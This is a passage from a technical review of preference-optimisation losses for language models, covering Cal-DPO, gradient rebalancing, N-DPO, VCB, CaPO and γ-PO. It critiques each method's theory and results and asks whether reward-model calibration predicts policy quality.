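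| Training | Summaries, against supervised | Summaries, against chosen | Dialogue, against supervised | Dialogue, against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.22% | 57.58% | 69.32% | 59.35% |
| DPO+NLL | 69.37% | 55.26% | 65.34% | 55.28% |
| DPOP | 72.95% | 58.82% | 68.77% | 57.91% |
| CPO | 73.13% | 58.89% | 72.30% | 63.39% |
| Cal-DPO | 75.61% | 59.37% | 73.52% | 64.61% |

Cal-DPO came first in every column, but its lead over CPO ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 points. The results tables have no error bars or spread over seeds, so it is unclear whether a second run would produce the same ranking. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, Cal-DPO reached 0.645, against 0.617 for DPO, 0.626 for PPO and 0.632 for DPOP.

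Xiao and colleagues searched for β among five values between 0.001 and 0.1, and their appendix gives 0.001 as the value used in the experiments, which sets the targets for the implicit rewards at +500 and −500. At the start of training, each squared term then has a gradient of magnitude 1,000 with respect to its implicit reward, against 0.5 for the log-sigmoid term. The optimiser they used, RMSprop, divides each gradient by its recent size, so the steps don't become thousands of times larger. But the gradients of the squared terms barely shrink while the implicit rewards are far from ±500, whereas DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected rewards grows.

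Peng's Advantage Model may have produced better results because it optimised the policy less aggressively, whereas part of Cal-DPO's improvement over DPO may come from moving the policy further. Xiao and colleagues found that a small β usually worked best, and they attribute the poor results with a large β to the policy staying too close to the reference policy. They tuned the settings of every baseline, which makes the comparison fairer, but without KL divergences we can't tell how far each policy moved.

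A β of 0.001 also fits poorly with the published reward curves, which rise. At that value the targets are ±500, and the ratio d_w/d_l stays close to 1 for much longer. In the worked example, the chosen response's implicit reward would fall by about 8 before it started to rise, making the response about 3,000 times less probable. The published runs may have used a larger β, or updates from other pairs may have raised the chosen responses' rewards.

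Xiao and colleagues varied only β, but removing one term at a time would have helped to settle these questions. A run with the squared terms alone would show whether Cal-DPO still needs a preference loss, and a run with only the chosen response's squared term would show whether the target for rejected responses matters. They also did not compare different weights for the terms, and they count it as an advantage that the method adds no new setting to tune.

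### Are the targets really true rewards?

Cal-DPO calibrates rewards to constant targets. Every chosen response has a "true" reward of 1/2, however much better it was than the rejected one. The target reward gap is always 1, which implies a 73% preference, so the targets treat every pair as equally clear. UltraFeedback includes GPT-4's score for each answer, and the film reviews have scores from the classifier, but the targets use neither. The experiments also don't measure calibration. For the film reviews, Xiao and colleagues could have checked the implicit rewards against the classifier's output, but they report only the average reward and how fluent the text was.

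The definition has a second problem. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the implicit reward of a response is

r(x, y)/β − log Z(x),

and Xiao and colleagues' definition leaves out log Z(x). DPO can ignore this term because it cancels within a pair, but a target for a single response can't. As Im and colleagues point out, rewards correspond directly to log ratios only when Z is 1.

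Suppose that half of the reference policy's probability lies on answers with a target of +5 and half on answers with a target of −5. To meet every target, the policy would have to multiply the first half by e⁵, or 148, and the second by e⁻⁵, or 0.007. The probabilities would then add up to cosh(5), about 74, instead of 1. Subtracting log 74, or 4.3, from both targets brings the total back to 1. The implicit rewards become +0.69 and −9.31, so the good answers double in probability and the bad ones fall almost to zero. This is the best policy for the stated rewards, but it has a squared penalty of 37. A policy with implicit rewards of about +0.69 and −5 is also possible and has a penalty of only 19, so the best policy does not minimise the penalty.

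This conflict is hard to see in a finite dataset. Two particular answers of a few hundred words have such a small share of the total probability that the policy can make one of them 148 times as probable without the total exceeding 1. The definition can therefore hold for all the training pairs. But Xiao and colleagues' theory averages over all of the reference policy's responses, so it assumes that the definition holds for everything the policy might write, which is impossible.

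The implicit reward of a single chosen response is also capped at −log π_ref(y_w|x), because no probability can exceed 1. If the reference policy gives a short summary a log-probability of −60, its implicit reward can't exceed +60, so it can reach a target of +5 but not one of +500. Rejected responses have no corresponding lower limit, because a probability can shrink indefinitely. When β is very small, the chosen and rejected targets are therefore less symmetrical than they look.

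Xiao and colleagues also state a theorem that Cal-DPO's loss, averaged over all of the reference policy's responses, is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the trained policy and the best policy. If so, a low enough loss would guarantee a policy close to the best one. A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose two responses both have a reward of zero, and the reference policy produces the second with a probability of one in a million. The best policy is then the reference policy itself, and Z is 1. A policy that produces each response half the time has a KL divergence of 6.2 from the best policy, but the claimed bound is 1.2.

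The mistake appears to be in the proof step that replaces a sum over all responses with an average weighted by the reference policy. That average gives almost no weight to responses the reference policy rarely produces. Likelihood displacement can shift probability to those responses, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the case that motivated the method. The practical results don't depend on the theorem.

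### Rebalancing the gradients

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy with no targets at all. They multiply the chosen response's part of the gradient by a factor α and the rejected response's part by 1/α, where

α = √(r*/r), r = d_w/d_l and r* = ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖.

This changes the ratio d_w/d_l from r to r*, the midpoint of the disentanglement band on a logarithmic scale, which leaves the most room for error on either side. In the earlier example, r is 1 and r* is 1.5, so α is 1.22.

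| Update | Weight on chosen | Weight on rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | −1.05 | +0.85 |
| Rebalanced DPO | 1.22 | 0.82 | +0.24 | −0.37 | +0.61 |

The rebalanced update separates the pair more slowly, but lowering DPO's learning rate would not have the same effect. Halving it would halve every change in the DPO row, and the chosen response would still become less likely.

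Chen and colleagues call the method "reward calibration", which could mislead because it changes only the balance between the two parts of the gradient. The numerical value of the loss stays the same, no implicit reward has a target, and the gaps need not match any preference probabilities. The rescaled update is generally no longer the gradient of DPO's loss, so the proof that DPO has the same best policy as reinforcement learning does not automatically carry over.

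Measuring both gradients in full would take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues measure them only in the output layer or the last trainable layers, which gave a similar band on a Mistral model. They also smooth the ratios with a moving average, so the correction reflects recent pairs in general and may not suit a particular pair. The correction added about 24 minutes to an 11-hour run on the Mistral model.

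They tested the method with seven losses. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference policy. TI-DPO gives important tokens more weight. The last three losses in the table have separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses, so d_w and d_l can change independently. The figures are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, measured after training on UltraFeedback.

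| Base loss | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, rebalanced | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| TI-DPO | 36.20 | 36.20 | 45.07 | 45.18 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DIL-LSIF | 36.23 | 36.38 | 45.12 | 45.35 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

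Most of the changes are tiny. The exceptions are DPO and DDRO on the Mistral model, and the DPO figure looks unreliable. The DDRO run had plainly collapsed, scoring zero on both mathematics benchmarks. The DPO run's scores match DDRO's to two decimal places on three of the other benchmarks (11.66, 29.12 and 22.70), yet the DPO model scored 37.60 on GSM8K, about as well as the models that had not collapsed. A model that had collapsed like DDRO should not do this well at school mathematics, so there may be an error in the evaluation or in the table. On the three benchmarks where DPO's and DDRO's scores differ, rebalancing raised DPO's average by only 0.17 points.

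The near-identical scores of the other Mistral runs may mean that training barely changed the model. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷, and Chen and colleagues updated only small added layers. If the policies hardly changed, there was little displacement to correct, so the test provides little evidence about the method.

The results on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained with a much higher learning rate, are more convincing. DPO averaged 26.91 on four benchmarks without rebalancing, and between 28.43 and 28.95 in five rebalanced runs with different amounts of smoothing. DeepSeek V3.2, acting as judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred the rebalanced DPO policy's answers to the baseline's 70.6% of the time. For DIL-BCE, which already tended to stay inside the band, it preferred the rebalanced policy's answers 51.4% of the time. This fits the gradient account, which predicts a large benefit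 where displacement occurs and almost none where it doesn't. The benefit still varied by task, and CPO's score on one knowledge benchmark fell.

### Holding a pair's probability steady

Im and colleagues start from the total probability of the two responses being compared. Suppose there are only three answers, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A labeller prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. One policy moves probability from A to B, giving 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Another moves probability from both A and B to C, giving 0.05, 0.2 and 0.75. DPO's loss is lower for the second policy because the ratio of B's probability to A's is 5.3 times its reference value, compared with 3.3 times for the first. But the second policy gives the unjudged answer C three-quarters of the time.

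Im and colleagues therefore penalise any change in the total for the pair:

λ · ( log [ (π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)) / (π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )².

In the example, the first policy keeps the total at 0.7 and incurs no penalty. The second reduces it to 0.25, for a penalty of 1.06λ. When the penalty is zero, the total is unchanged, so if the gap favours the chosen response, that response must have gained probability and displacement has not occurred.

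Whole responses have extremely small probabilities that depend heavily on length, so in practice Im and colleagues replace each probability with its geometric mean per token. This makes training more stable but weakens the argument. For example, suppose two answers of 100 tokens each have a mean token probability of 0.5 under the reference policy. If training changes the means to 0.55 for the chosen answer and 0.45 for the rejected one, they still sum to 1 and the penalty is zero. But the chosen answer as a whole is now nearly 14,000 (1.1¹⁰⁰) times as probable, and the pair's total probability has grown almost 7,000-fold. The penalty therefore keeps the pair's average token probability steady rather than its total probability.

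The resulting method, N-DPO, keeps the pair's level stable without setting the size of the gap. The table compares what each loss determines when its terms are fully satisfied.

| Loss | Size of the gap | Level of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| IPO | 1/(2β) | Not fixed |
| Cal-DPO | About 1/β | Centred near zero |
| Rebalanced DPO | Not fixed | Not fixed, but each step favours the chosen response |
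| N-DPO | Not fixed | Combined token-level probability matches the reference policy |

Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the change in their average score on seven tests of knowledge and common sense. N-SimPO adds the same penalty to SimPO.

| Training | Mistral win rate | Mistral tests | Llama 3.1 win rate | Llama 3.1 tests | OLMo win rate | OLMo tests |
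|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.66% | −2.80 | 21.72% | −3.25 | 8.96% | −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 25.48% | −0.98 | 24.97% | +3.04 | 9.88% | +0.72 |
| SimPO | 26.34% | −3.27 | 26.74% | +1.14 | 5.15% | −0.73 |
| N-SimPO | 26.05% | −3.41 | 25.54% | +3.69 | 8.70% | −4.81 |

N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures for all three models. On Llama, it preserved earlier skills that DPO damaged. The relative gain in Llama's win rate is 15%, not the "over 20%" that Im and colleagues state in their text. The results with SimPO are mixed. On OLMo, the penalty raised the win rate but lowered scores on the knowledge tests by about four points.

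N-DPO also divides each log-probability in the DPO loss by the length of the response, so the comparison in the table mixes two changes. To separate them, Im and colleagues ran the length-normalised loss with λ at zero, and found that a non-zero λ improved the AlpacaEval results further. They don't report how far each policy moved in KL divergence, and a penalty on changes in token probabilities may restrain the policy generally.

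They also checked how often the implicit reward ranks new pairs correctly. For Llama and OLMo, N-DPO's accuracy was mostly a little higher than DPO's. For Mistral it supposedly rose from 55% to 82% on Anthropic's data and from 81% to 94.28% on UltraFeedback, while falling from 66% to 56% on HelpSteer2. The other models show no comparable changes, and 94.28% is exactly the model's win rate on an earlier version of AlpacaEval, so someone may have copied that number by mistake.

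Neither the N-DPO paper nor the gradient rebalancing paper evaluates Cal-DPO, so neither tests whether fixed targets for each response work better than holding the pair's level steady.

### Does a likelier chosen response mean better answers?

The case for all three remedies depends on displacement harming the policy. The experiments provide stronger evidence that it harms earlier skills than that it harms the quality of answers. DPO raised Llama's win rate from 18.8% to 21.7% even though the chosen responses in its training data became less likely.

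Forcing up the probability of the chosen responses can also make answers worse. When Im and colleagues added supervised training on the chosen responses to DPO, Llama's win rate dropped to 4.1% and Mistral's to 20.1%, although Mistral's average on the knowledge tests rose by 3.9 points. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, DPO+NLL had lower win rates than plain DPO on both tasks. A policy can make the chosen answers more likely by copying everything about them, including features that had nothing to do with the labeller's choice. Cal-DPO and N-DPO may do better because the rejected response still plays an important part in their losses.

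Im and colleagues' measurements on single tokens suggest why DPO can improve answers while the chosen ones become less likely. In the Llama model trained with DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10, making it some 22,000 times less probable. One such token is enough to give a whole response a strongly negative implicit reward, even though the policy may only have stopped using one word at that point and may still write an otherwise similar answer.

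N-DPO mostly shrank these extreme falls and left the other tokens alone. The penalty's gradient is larger for less likely tokens, which is enough to concentrate the correction on those that fell furthest, but the effect is smaller than Im and colleagues suggest. They say the gradient for a token is inversely proportional to its probability, so a token ten million times less likely than the others would dominate the update. But in a language model's output layer, the gradient of a token's log-probability can't be longer than √2, however improbable the token is. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the length is about 0.01, so a very unlikely token can outweigh one that the model is nearly sure of by a factor of about a hundred.

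## Does it help to train on the size of the reward gap as well as its sign?

Cal-DPO uses the same targets for every pair, no matter how much better the chosen response was. When the pairs come from a reward model's scores, the developer already has an estimate of that difference, but DPO uses only which response scored higher.

Suppose the policy writes three answers to the bread question, and the reward model scores them 2.0 (A), 0.1 (B) and 0.0 (C). Ranking the answers gives three training pairs: A over B, A over C and B over C. A wins twice, C loses twice, and B wins once and loses once. If the updates for different answers don't interfere, DPO pushes A up and C down equally hard and keeps B halfway between them, but the scores put B almost level with C. If the scores are calibrated, 87% of people would prefer A to B but only 52% would prefer B to C, so the label for the last pair is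 nearly random.

### Value-based calibration

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Forget Your Reward Values*, propose a loss that keeps this information, called value-based calibration (VCB). It starts from DPO's equation for the reward in terms of the best policy, the reference policy and Z(x). DPO uses that equation to replace the score in its loss. Mao and colleagues instead subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another:

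β log(π_best(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_best(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Z(x) cancels, but the scores remain. Mao and colleagues also multiply each prompt's KL penalty by s(x), the standard deviation of the scores of the sampled responses to that prompt. This divides the right-hand side by s(x). The VCB loss is the squared difference between the two sides, with the policy in training in place of the best policy:

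( β log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) − (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / s(x) )².

The three bread scores have a standard deviation of 0.92. Dividing each score gap by this gives a target of 1.9/0.92, or 2.06, for A over B and 0.11 for B over C, so the policy should favour A over B much more strongly than B over C. At the β of 0.05 used in the experiments, A's log-probability has to rise by 41 relative to B's, and B's has to rise by 2.2 relative to C's.

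Dividing all the scores by 100 gives 0.020, 0.001 and 0. The standard deviation also becomes 100 times smaller, so the targets don't change. A reward gap of 0.019 means that 50.5% of people would prefer A to B, yet VCB trains the policy to favour A as strongly as when 87% would. GRPO's division causes the same problem when it amplifies noise.

VCB uses a gap's size only relative to other gaps on the same prompt. With just two responses, the standard deviation is always half the gap, so VCB's target is always 2. IPO's target is also fixed.

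Mao and colleagues combine a prompt's pairs with a formula that emphasises those with the largest losses:

λ log Σ exp(pair loss / λ).

With λ at 0.2, as in the experiments, the pair A and C gets 91% of the weight at the start of training, the pair A and B gets 9%, and the pair B and C gets almost none. Near-ties thus have little influence when the same prompt also has pairs with clear differences. But a prompt whose responses are all nearly tied still counts as much as any other.

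### How well VCB worked

The experiments used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries. The supervised model wrote 8 responses to each dialogue prompt and 16 summaries of each post. DPO and the other order-based losses used pairs ranked by the same reward model. The table gives the share of comparisons that VCB won minus the share that DPO won, in percentage points.

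| Judge | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward model | 17.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4 | 6.5 | 20.9 |
| Two doctoral students | 7.0 | 17.0 |

The students judged answers to only 100 prompts per task, so their preference for VCB on dialogue could be due to chance. Mao and colleagues attribute GPT-4's weaker preference on dialogue to the reward model, which was 67.8% accurate on dialogue and 73.3% on summaries. This is plausible, since a policy trained on the size of the gaps also learns from errors in their size. But the tasks also differed in response length and in how many responses the policy sampled.

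To test robustness, Mao and colleagues applied the policies trained on Reddit posts to news articles. VCB won 54.3% of comparisons with DPO and lost 37.8%, a slightly smaller lead than on Reddit. The final win rate changed little when they varied β and λ, which they present as evidence of stability. This shows that VCB isn't very sensitive to those two settings, but not that its training curves are smooth or that different seeds give similar results. They say dividing by the standard deviation stabilises training, but they didn't test VCB without the division.

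### Other targets for the gap

Without the division, the target is the reward gap. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues use this approach in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) to transfer a reward model's scores to the policy. *REBEL* (2024) also fits relative rewards by least squares, but it collects new data as training proceeds. It doesn't need the clipping or extra networks that policy-gradient methods use to keep training stable, and the paper reports that it matched and sometimes outperformed more complex methods.

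*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that includes DPO, IPO and a form of REINFORCE. Researchers can use it to vary one choice at a time, such as the loss, the number of responses per prompt, or the source of the reward (a separate model or the policy itself).

Calibrated preference optimisation (CaPO) instead trains the model so that the difference in implicit rewards matches the difference in expected win rates. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) developed it for text-to-image models in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They sample several images for a prompt and replace each image's score with its expected win rate against the others. As in Preference as Reward (PAR), this is the sigmoid of the score gap, averaged over the other samples. For the three bread answers, the win rates are 0.88, 0.33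 and 0.30. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many steps, and the probability of a finished image is too hard to compute. Lee and colleagues therefore base the implicit reward on how much better the trained model predicts the noise in an image than the reference model does.

The table compares the targets for β times the difference in log ratios.

| Method | Target | A over B | A over B, scores divided by 100 |
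|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | A constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| VCB | Reward gap divided by the prompt's standard deviation | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Reward-model distillation | Reward gap | 1.9 | 0.019 |
| REBEL | Reward gap, on newly collected data | 1.9 | 0.019 |
| Reward-aware preference optimisation | Gap from a separate reward model or an implicit reward | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| CaPO | Difference in expected win rate | 0.55 | 0.007 |

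### When the supplied gaps are wrong

If a reward model doubles every gap, DPO's labels stay the same. A policy trained on the raw gaps learns the doubled gaps, as if the developer had halved β. VCB cancels the doubling, even when only some prompts are affected, but it can't correct a reward model that exaggerates some gaps more than others on the same prompt. CaPO limits the effect because win rates can't exceed 1. Doubling the bread scores raises CaPO's target for A over B from 0.55 to 0.69. But CaPO computes its win rates from the reward gaps, so they can't be better calibrated than those gaps.

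An ensemble of reward models can help if the models make different errors. If five models' reward gaps have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45. But if all five overrate long answers by one point, so does the average. When CaPO combines several reward models, it averages their win rates instead of their raw scores, so the model with the widest spread of scores doesn't dominate.

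### CaPO against IPO

Lee and colleagues describe IPO as a special case of CaPO in which the target is always 1. (The table's value of 0.5 corresponds to a different choice of β.) A difference in win rates could reach 1 only if the chosen image were certain to beat every other sample and the rejected one certain to lose to all of them, so IPO treats every pair as if it were this extreme case.

The table gives the win rate of each fine-tuned version of the image generator SDXL against the original. Each version was trained with a single reward model, which also judged its win rate.

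| Reward model | DPO | IPO | CaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS (general preference) | 58.5% | 56.8% | 61.1% |
| VQA (match with the prompt) | 50.6% | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| VILA (visual appeal) | 81.8% | 76.1% | 83.1% |

These win rates may partly reflect exploitation of the reward models' flaws. The two reward models not used in each run give more informative judgements, and CaPO beat IPO in five of those six comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points. CaPO also raised the training reward more than IPO did, so it probably didn't win by optimising less. The comparison covers only finished models, so it provides no evidence about the stability of training.

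### Margins that depend on the policy

A developer can also set a different target for each pair without a separate reward model. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, propose γ-PO, which subtracts a margin from the implicit reward gap of each pair:

−log σ(gap − γᵢ).

The method raises the margin when the gap is large and lowers it when the gap is small, while a penalty keeps the margins close to a common value. Suppose the common value is 0.5. For a pair with a gap of 0, lowering the margin to 0.2 reduces the push from 0.62 to 0.55. For a pair with a gap of 2, raising the margin to 0.8 increases the push from 0.18 to 0.23. The pair with the small gap still gets the stronger push, but by less than before.

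Sun and colleagues interpret a small gap as a sign that the preference is ambiguous. But the gap is computed from the policy being trained, so a small gap may also mean that the policy hasn't yet learned a clear preference. At the start of DPO training, every implicit reward is zero, so all pairs look equally ambiguous. A separate reward model chose the best and worst of five responses to form each pair, so an independent estimate of the gap was available, but the γ-PO margin doesn't use it.

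They also argue that γ-PO smooths the labels of ambiguous pairs, treating each label as wrong with a small probability ε. They derive ε by setting the values of two losses equal. With a gap of 1, a common margin of 0.5 and a reduced margin of 0.4, this gives an ε of about −3%, which is impossible for a probability. Setting the gradients equal instead, which is more relevant to training, gives about +2%, so the general idea is better supported than the formula. The approximation also requires the change in margin to be much smaller than the gap, so it doesn't apply to pairs with the smallest gaps.

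Sun and colleagues applied γ-PO to SimPO, which uses a single margin for all pairs, and tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 1.1 percentage points for Llama 3, 1.9 for Mistral, 1.1 for Gemma 2 and 5.7 for Qwen2.5. The standard errors of the uncontrolled win rates were about 1.4 points, so only the Qwen improvement is clearly larger than the noise. Arena-Hard scores improved more consistently, by 2.2 to 6.7 points. These benchmarks evaluate the final models and don't measure training stability.

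### A learned scale for each prompt

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, published in September 2026, use human ratings of preference strength. In the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, annotators also rated how strongly they preferred the chosen response, from 1 to 3. With k as this rating and "gap" as β times the difference in log ratios, their main loss is

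−log σ((gap − k) / q(x)).

A stronger preference requires a larger reward gap. The scale q(x) controls how strongly the loss responds to a gap that is too small or too large. When the gap equals the margin k, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 1/(2q), which is 1 when q is 1/2 and 0.25 when q is 2. Another version divides only the gap by q, so doubling q also doubles the gap needed to reach the margin.

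In an earlier version, Khorasani and colleagues learned the scale and the policy together. Most gaps were smaller than their margins, so the network could lower the loss just by making q larger. Almost every scale ended near the upper limit of 2, with an average of 1.99.

To avoid this, the final method estimates the scale before training the policy. It divides the prompts into five groups and trains five *pilot policies* with q fixed at 1, each on four of the groups. Each pilot then computes the gaps for the group it didn't train on. A small neural network receives a compressed representation of each prompt and learns a scale that minimises

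average of log(1 + exp((k − gap) / q(x))) + 0.01 × average of (log q(x))².

The network's scales must lie between 1/2 and 2 and have a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts. They tend to be smaller on prompts where the pilots exceed the margin and larger where the pilots fall short. Khorasani and colleagues then freeze the network and train the final policy, pushing it less on prompts where the pilots fell short.

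### Can preferences reveal the scale?

A single comparison can't determine both the reward gap and the scale. When k = 1, a gap of 1.5 and a scale of 1 give (1.5 − 1)/1 = 0.5, and a gap of 2 and a scale of 2 also give (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Several comparisons on one prompt can determine both if their margins don't add up the way score differences must.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a strength of 1. The gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps. Adding the scaled values for A over B and B over C, then subtracting the value for A over C, cancels all three gaps and leaves

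−(1 + 1 − 1)/q = −1/q.

If the result is −0.5, then q is 2. If the strength for A over C had been 2, the margins would also have cancelled, and any positive q would have fitted. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the comparisons determine the scale if and only if no set of numbers, one per response, has differences that match all the margins.

None of the 6,765 training prompts in HelpSteer2 meet this condition, and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 do, excluding pairs that compare a response with itself. The theorem also assumes that the exact scaled values are known, but a dataset contains only people's choices and ratings. The network can still learn a useful scale by combining information from similar prompts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this scale measures uncertainty.

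Khorasani and colleagues' own tests give reason to doubt that the scale identifies prompts on which annotators disagree. When they trained similar networks to predict how much annotators disagreed, the predictions based on prompts had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual disagreement. The scale may instead identify prompts that are difficult for the pilots for other reasons.

### What the learned scale achieved

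The strongest version also divides each response's log ratio by the response's length. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer3. A Skywork reward model judged the comparisons with DPO on HelpSteer3, and GPT-4.1 judged AlpacaEval.

| Training | Wins against DPO, 400 prompts | Wins against DPO, 800 prompts | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.4% |
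| Strength margins | 58.1% | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Margins and learned scale | 59.4% | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Margins and length normalisation | 62.0% | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| All three | 68.0% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

The last two rows are the best test of the scale, because both policies use the same margins and length normalisation. On the 800 prompts, the policy with the learned scale beat the one without it 57.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%), with slightly shorter answers. Because the scales have a geometric mean of 1, the method mainly strengthens the push on some prompts and weakens it on others. Without length normalisation, however, the learned scale made little difference on this model.

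The confidence interval reflects the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs, and the main experiments used only one seed. The study also does not report the finished policies' KL divergences, so it is unclear how far each policy moved. Fitting the scale took five pilots with 1,133 updates in total, compared with 150 for the final policy, and the study did not compare methods at equal total compute.

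Khorasani and colleagues repeated three earlier versions of the method with a second seed, using a 1-billion-parameter model. The win rates against DPO changed by less than one percentage point, but the average lead in reward-model score at least doubled for all three. This is a limited test of sensitivity to the seed, and they do not report whether training curves oscillated or diverged.

When they reran γ-PO with DPO as its base, the 8-billion-parameter policy won 49.8% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on the 800 prompts. On AlpacaEval, it scored 14.8%, against 16.4% for ordinary DPO. Sun and colleagues' main results used SimPO as the base, so this is not a direct failure to replicate them.

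The clearest failure was β-DPO, a baseline that adjusts β for each batch. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it did slightly better than DPO on all four models. In Khorasani and colleagues' run on HelpSteer3, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with β-DPO won only 8.7% of comparisons with DPO on the 800 prompts, and its answers were more than twice as long. The rule for adjusting β may be responsible. With their settings, β falls from 0.05 to its minimum of 0.001 if the average log-ratio gap in a batch is 4.9 below the running average. Log ratios add up over all the tokens in a response, so a drop this large could easily occur with long answers. β-DPO won 57.6% of comparisons with DPO on HelpSteer2, where the responses were shorter and the model was smaller.

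## Does a better calibrated reward model predict steadier training?

Measuring a reward model's calibration takes some labelled pairs and little computation, while training a policy against the model takes much more computation. Expected calibration error (ECE) would therefore be a useful early check if a low value predicted steady training. The closest evidence comes from studies that measured many reward models, trained a policy with each and checked which measurements predicted the result.

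### Nine reward models and a public vote

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained nine policies that differed only in the reward model used. They sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and scored them all with each reward model. The response a reward model scored highest became its chosen response, and the rejected response came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for every reward model. They trained the policies on these pairs with DPO, then put them on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

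The researchers had also tested each reward model on about 16,000 human preferences between answers from 20 language models. They calculated seven measures, including a Brier score, and accuracy on single pairs predicted the votes best. The table gives this accuracy, the Brier score and the Arena score of the resulting policy.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Brier score | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
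| Athene-70B | 66.6% | 0.07 | 1216 |
| Athene-8B | 64.6% | 0.10 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.20 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.20 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.10 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.11 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.07 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.20 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.14 | 1172 |

The starting model scored 1178, and each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the last four policies may be no worse than the starting model. Across the nine reward models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena score, while the Brier score has a correlation of −0.06. Lower Brier scores are better, so if the Brier score were a useful predictor, its correlation would be strongly negative. With only nine reward models, though, the true correlation for the Brier score could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.6.

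This Brier score also differs from the one for preference pairs because it measures how well a reward model's verdicts, added up over many prompts, predict which of two language models ranks higher. Language models used as judges, which give verdicts instead of scores, get a Brier score in the same way.

The calibration of the reward gaps could not have affected this training, because DPO received only the order of the responses. A calibration measure could have predicted the votes only if well-calibrated reward models also ranked responses better. The votes also measured the quality of the finished policies, which is weak evidence of how steady the training was.

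Frick and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. If so, the same may apply to calibration, and a developer should look at the ECE of each domain, because pooling can hide overconfidence in one domain and underconfidence in another.

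### Benchmark accuracy, best-of-N and PPO

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied more reward models and two uses of their scores in *RewardBench 2*. For best-of-N, 113 reward models each picked from 16 responses by a supervised version of Tulu 3 8B, on seven sets of tasks. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its picks.

The benchmark was much less predictive of PPO results. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data scored 60.3. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO model, provided that they suited the starting model and the PPO prompts. Reward models built on Llama Instruct instead of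 Tulu did much worse, including some with top benchmark scores, and lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also did much worse.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Frick's experiment, the chosen response was a best-of-16 pick, so it makes sense that accuracy mattered there as it did for best-of-N.

The PPO results can't show whether some runs were steadier than others, because Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint over several settings. A run that peaked and then collapsed would get the same score as one that stayed at its peak.

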